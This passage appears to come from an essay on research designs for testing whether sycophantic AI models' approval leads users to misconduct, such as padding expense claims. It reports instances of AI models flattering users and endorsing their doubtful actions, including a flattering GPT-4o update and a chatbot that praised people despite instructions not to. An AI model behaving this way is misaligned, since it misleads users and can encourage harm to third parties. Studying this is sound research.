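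Dropout can make an assistant seem to change behavior when it hasn't. Suppose 10% of people in every arm pad their claims, and an assistant that challenges users causes 30% of the padders to drop out but only 10% of everyone else. Padders then make up 8% of those who stay, so the assistant seems to have made people more honest. In Kirk's trial, 91% of those who started treatment reached the final session, with no difference between arms. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, fewer people dropped out of the group without AI (10%) than out of the AI arms, and the difference is probably not due to chance. Researchers who use employers' records can largely avoid the problem by including everyone they assigned, even those who dropped out.

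Participants may also ignore their assignment and open another assistant. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), a five-week study, checked a random 20% of accounts early on and reminded people to use their assigned AI for ten minutes a day. Dropping those who didn't comply would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removes, because people choose whether to comply. Keeping everyone in the group they were assigned to is safer, although it dilutes the measured effect. If 30% of people never use the assistant, a true effect of four percentage points will look like 2.8.

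### Changing the style between conversations

Researchers can also have the same person use different chatbot styles at different times. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, about 1,500 people each made ten choices. They made three or four after talking to an ordinary chatbot, another three or four after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their initial leaning, and the rest without a chat. Some choices affected other people's money, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger.

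This design needs fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. If half of the variation in conduct comes from lasting differences between people, it needs about a quarter as many as a trial with separate groups. The extra sycophancy weakened the ordinary chatbot's moderating influence, but it didn't make choices detectably more extreme than having no chat. That is mild evidence against a large effect of approval on the choice under discussion, but it isn't evidence about misconduct, since the chatbot encouraged generous leanings as readily as selfish ones.

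An app could randomly assign the assistant to be approving or neutral in each conversation, then ask a week later whether the user had done what they discussed. This would work well for measuring the direct effect of endorsement, because each act belongs to one conversation. Spillover to other behavior would be harder to measure, because if the assistant approves of something on Monday and stays neutral on Wednesday, a padded expense claim on Friday could follow from either conversation. The longer licensing lasts, the more it carries over into neutral periods and shrinks the measured difference. Randomizing by month would reduce this carryover, but the study would need more users.

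### Holding back a model change

Companies already run the kind of experiment that could include enough people. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes one at Alibaba, which gave an AI system to 302 randomly chosen customer service workers and held it back from another 345 for 17 days, then gave it to everyone the next day. The researchers used records from the two weeks before the launch to check that the groups had started out alike. An AI developer could release a less sycophantic model in the same way, keeping a small random share of users on the old one for a few months.

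The developer should change only the instructions about approval, because a new model usually also differs from the old one in accuracy, speed and much else. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a vendor's test of its own sales agent, shows how to keep the rest constant. Visitors to 100 shopping sites were randomly assigned different models with the same chat window, greeting and instructions. The researchers also ran an "A/A test", which compares groups given identical treatment and should find no difference. It passed on 98 of the 100 sites.

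An AI developer can't see Dana's mileage claim. An employer that supplies the assistant and pays the expenses could see both her conversations and her claims, and could check a random sample of claims against map distances. But if Dana tells a colleague in the neutral group that pasted signatures are fine, the approval reaches that group too. The employer could randomize whole offices instead, but randomizing 40 offices provides much less information than randomizing 4,000 employees individually. The employer might also prefer not to publish an embarrassing result, so outside researchers should preregister the analysis and have the right to publish the results.

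### Model updates as natural experiments

When a developer changes a model for everyone at once, researchers can compare conduct before and after. The usual method is an interrupted time series, which fits a line with a possible break at the update:

outcome = a + b × (day) + c × (1 after the update, 0 before) + e × (days since the update)

Here b is the existing trend, c is any sudden jump, and e is any change in the trend. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used this method to test whether the mood and topics of posts in a forum for people with AI partners changed after GPT-5 was released in August 2025.

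Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used a simpler version on 137,154 Reddit posts. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Dai and colleagues caution that a causal claim would need further checks and strong assumptions. Forum posts are also a poor measure of misconduct, because people post what they find worth sharing, and few would post about a padded claim.

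Updates are harder to study than the formula suggests. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users who loved its style had time to protest or leave, so ChatGPT's users were not quite the same group afterwards. A release date also may not mark a lasting change in the model's behavior. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that tests of GPT-5 through its developer interface gave opposite results in August and October 2025.

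OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a cleaner case, because users didn't ask for the extra flattery and it lasted only days. A researcher could compare companies whose staff used ChatGPT with companies that used another assistant. If the average mileage claim rose from 40 to 43 miles in the first group and from 38 to 40 in the second, the estimated effect would be one mile (3 − 2). But few people file a claim in any given week, and a few days of flattery may be too little to change anyone's behavior.

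### Good and bad deeds in daily life

These designs all need a measure of conduct, and one option is to ask people about their conduct several times a day. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) used this method and reported licensing outside the laboratory. They signaled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, people said whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour.

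Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality* reports on a study in which people who had done something good were about 4% more likely than average to do something bad later that day, and about 5% less likely to do something else good. The study deserves some weight because it covered ordinary life and had a large sample, but the good deeds weren't randomly assigned, so it can't establish that they caused the later behavior.

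Good and bad deeds can be correlated without either causing the other, because people have more opportunity for both on days they spend with other people. Suppose people spend half their days with others, when 20% do something good and 10% do something bad, and half mostly alone, when the figures are 5% and 2%. Four-fifths of good deeds then happen on days with others, so 8.4% of people who do something good also do something bad that day, compared with 6% of people overall. But days with others would also produce more later good deeds, and Hofmann found fewer, so this can't be the whole explanation. Tiredness might account for the rest, since someone who spent the morning helping a friend move has less energy for kindness in the afternoon.

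Self-reports can also be biased in opposite directions. Someone who has just recorded a good deed may be thinking about morality and notice a rude remark they would otherwise have forgotten. Moral credentials would instead cause underreporting, because people don't report acts that no longer look bad to them.

The pattern may not apply to Dana anyway, because Dana received approval rather than doing a good deed. Hofmann and colleagues found that people who had received a good deed were more likely to do one later. If a kind word from an assistant feels like a good deed from someone else, we would expect better conduct based on their data.

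Phone surveys would be more useful within a randomized trial, where busy days are equally common in every arm. They should ask about facts, such as "did you claim any miles you didn't drive?", because an assistant's approval could change what people count as wrong. They would also need many participants. Hofmann and colleagues collected 13,240 reports, of which 3,828 described a moral or immoral event. Only about 490 of those concerned honesty or dishonesty, including events that people had only seen or heard about.

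### Other people's reports, real money and follow-up

Partners and colleagues can report conduct that the user would deny or hasn't noticed. The five-week study asked users whether their AI use had caused problems with other people, which requires them to judge the cause themselves. It would be better to ask about specific behavior, such as whether the user apologized after their last argument, and to ask a partner who doesn't know which study group the user is in. Researchers could then infer the cause by comparing the groups. However, partners see only part of a person's life and would rarely know about a mileage claim.

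Researchers could use real transactions, which leave a record. They could pay participants $5 too much and see who mentions it, or lend them a small sum and see who repays it. Some people won't notice an overpayment, so the payment message should state both the amount due and the amount sent. Repayment also depends on whether participants have the money, but random assignment should balance this across groups.

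To measure the direct endorsement effect, researchers need to know whether users did what the assistant approved of. Most people in the study by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed an AI's advice, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed behavior when money was at stake. In a follow-up, researchers should therefore ask users for evidence beyond their own accounts, such as the message they sent, and ask the same of people whose assistant stayed neutral.

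### What conversation logs can show

Logs record what users ask for and how assistants reply, on a larger scale than any trial can. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations found that in the more serious cases, many users wanted a moral verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?" In one group of conversations, users relied on the AI's harsh judgments of neighbors, relatives and business opponents to justify increasingly aggressive actions against them. These actions are the study's closest example of harmful conduct, and they would be a direct endorsement effect if the AI's judgments caused them.

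The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, and found signs of regretted actions in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 270) and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, since many people who regret something never go back and tell the chatbot.

But the study was about users losing control of their own judgment, not wronging others. Someone who pads a claim without misgivings may be acting on their own values, and so wouldn't be counted. The first filter also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. In its summary of the research, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly confirm harm from snapshots of conversations, and suggests interviews, analysis across several sessions and randomized trials.

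Logs alone can't show whether a reply caused a user's behavior, because nobody knows what the same user would have done after a different reply. Trends over time can't show this either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potentially harmful patterns became more common around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in 2025. But the rise took months, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, so Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the models.

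Logs are more informative when they come from a trial. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) linked 17,930 turns of conversation with a career-advice chatbot to participants' surveys. The chatbot praised people in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter. The amount of flattery was not associated with any outcome. This is only weak evidence that flattery is harmless, because nobody randomized how much of it each person received, and the outcomes concerned career plans rather than misconduct.

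### Consent and privacy

Researchers who expect a sycophantic assistant to make people behave worse need a good reason to give people one. Kirk's trial had ethics approval and informed consent, a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, weekly debriefs and a full explanation at the end. These measures protect participants, but not the people they might wrong. If approval raised the share of people who pad a claim from 10% to 12%, 1,500 people given an approving assistant would make 30 extra false claims, which would be paid by employers who had not agreed to take part.

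Researchers can avoid most of this by only reducing the assistant's approval, never increasing it. One group keeps the assistant it already uses, and the other gets a less sycophantic version, so nobody receives more flattery than they would have anyway. But the trial can't test stronger flattery than current products offer. Withholding an improvement from the first group also raises a milder version of the same concern, so a company running the trial should set an end date and stop early if harm appears.

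Consent is harder to obtain when full disclosure could change the result. Participants can agree in advance to use an assistant whose style may vary, then be told afterwards which style they had. Companies often rely on terms of service that few people read as consent for their experiments. That may be enough for testing the color of a button, but researchers should ask users for explicit consent before studying whether they become dishonest.

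Linking someone's chats to their expense claims would create a file that could get them fired. But a trial needs only the average for each arm, so an independent body could match the records, calculate the averages and delete the individual records. Anthropic has let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations through a tool that shows them only totals, and Imperial College London audited the privacy of the shared data. The researchers can't read the conversations, though, so mistakes in sorting them are hard to catch.

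Users could also be allowed to delete conversations before researchers see them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), only six people used this option, removing 14 queries. People might delete more in a study of misconduct, so researchers should compare the number of deletions between arms.

### Small effects and many users

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Suppose 1% of them, or nine million people, describe something doubtful in a given week and receive approval. If 5% of those people would do some unrelated wrong anyway, and approval raises this to 5.1%, the result is 9,000 extra wrongs a week:

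9,000,000 × (0.051 − 0.050) = 9,000

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the small social effects they found could add up in the same way. But the 0.1 points used in this example for spillover into misconduct are invented. If the true effect is zero, the total is zero however many people use ChatGPT. If praise instead makes people slightly more honest, the same calculation would show thousands of wrongs prevented.

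A large user base also magnifies uncertainty. A trial with 2,000 people per arm that found no difference would have a margin of error of about 1.35 percentage points. Multiplied by nine million, that result would be compatible with anything from 120,000 fewer wrongs a week to 120,000 more. Detecting a true increase of 0.1 points would take about 750,000 people per arm, which is beyond any academic trial but feasible for a company that withholds a model change from some users.
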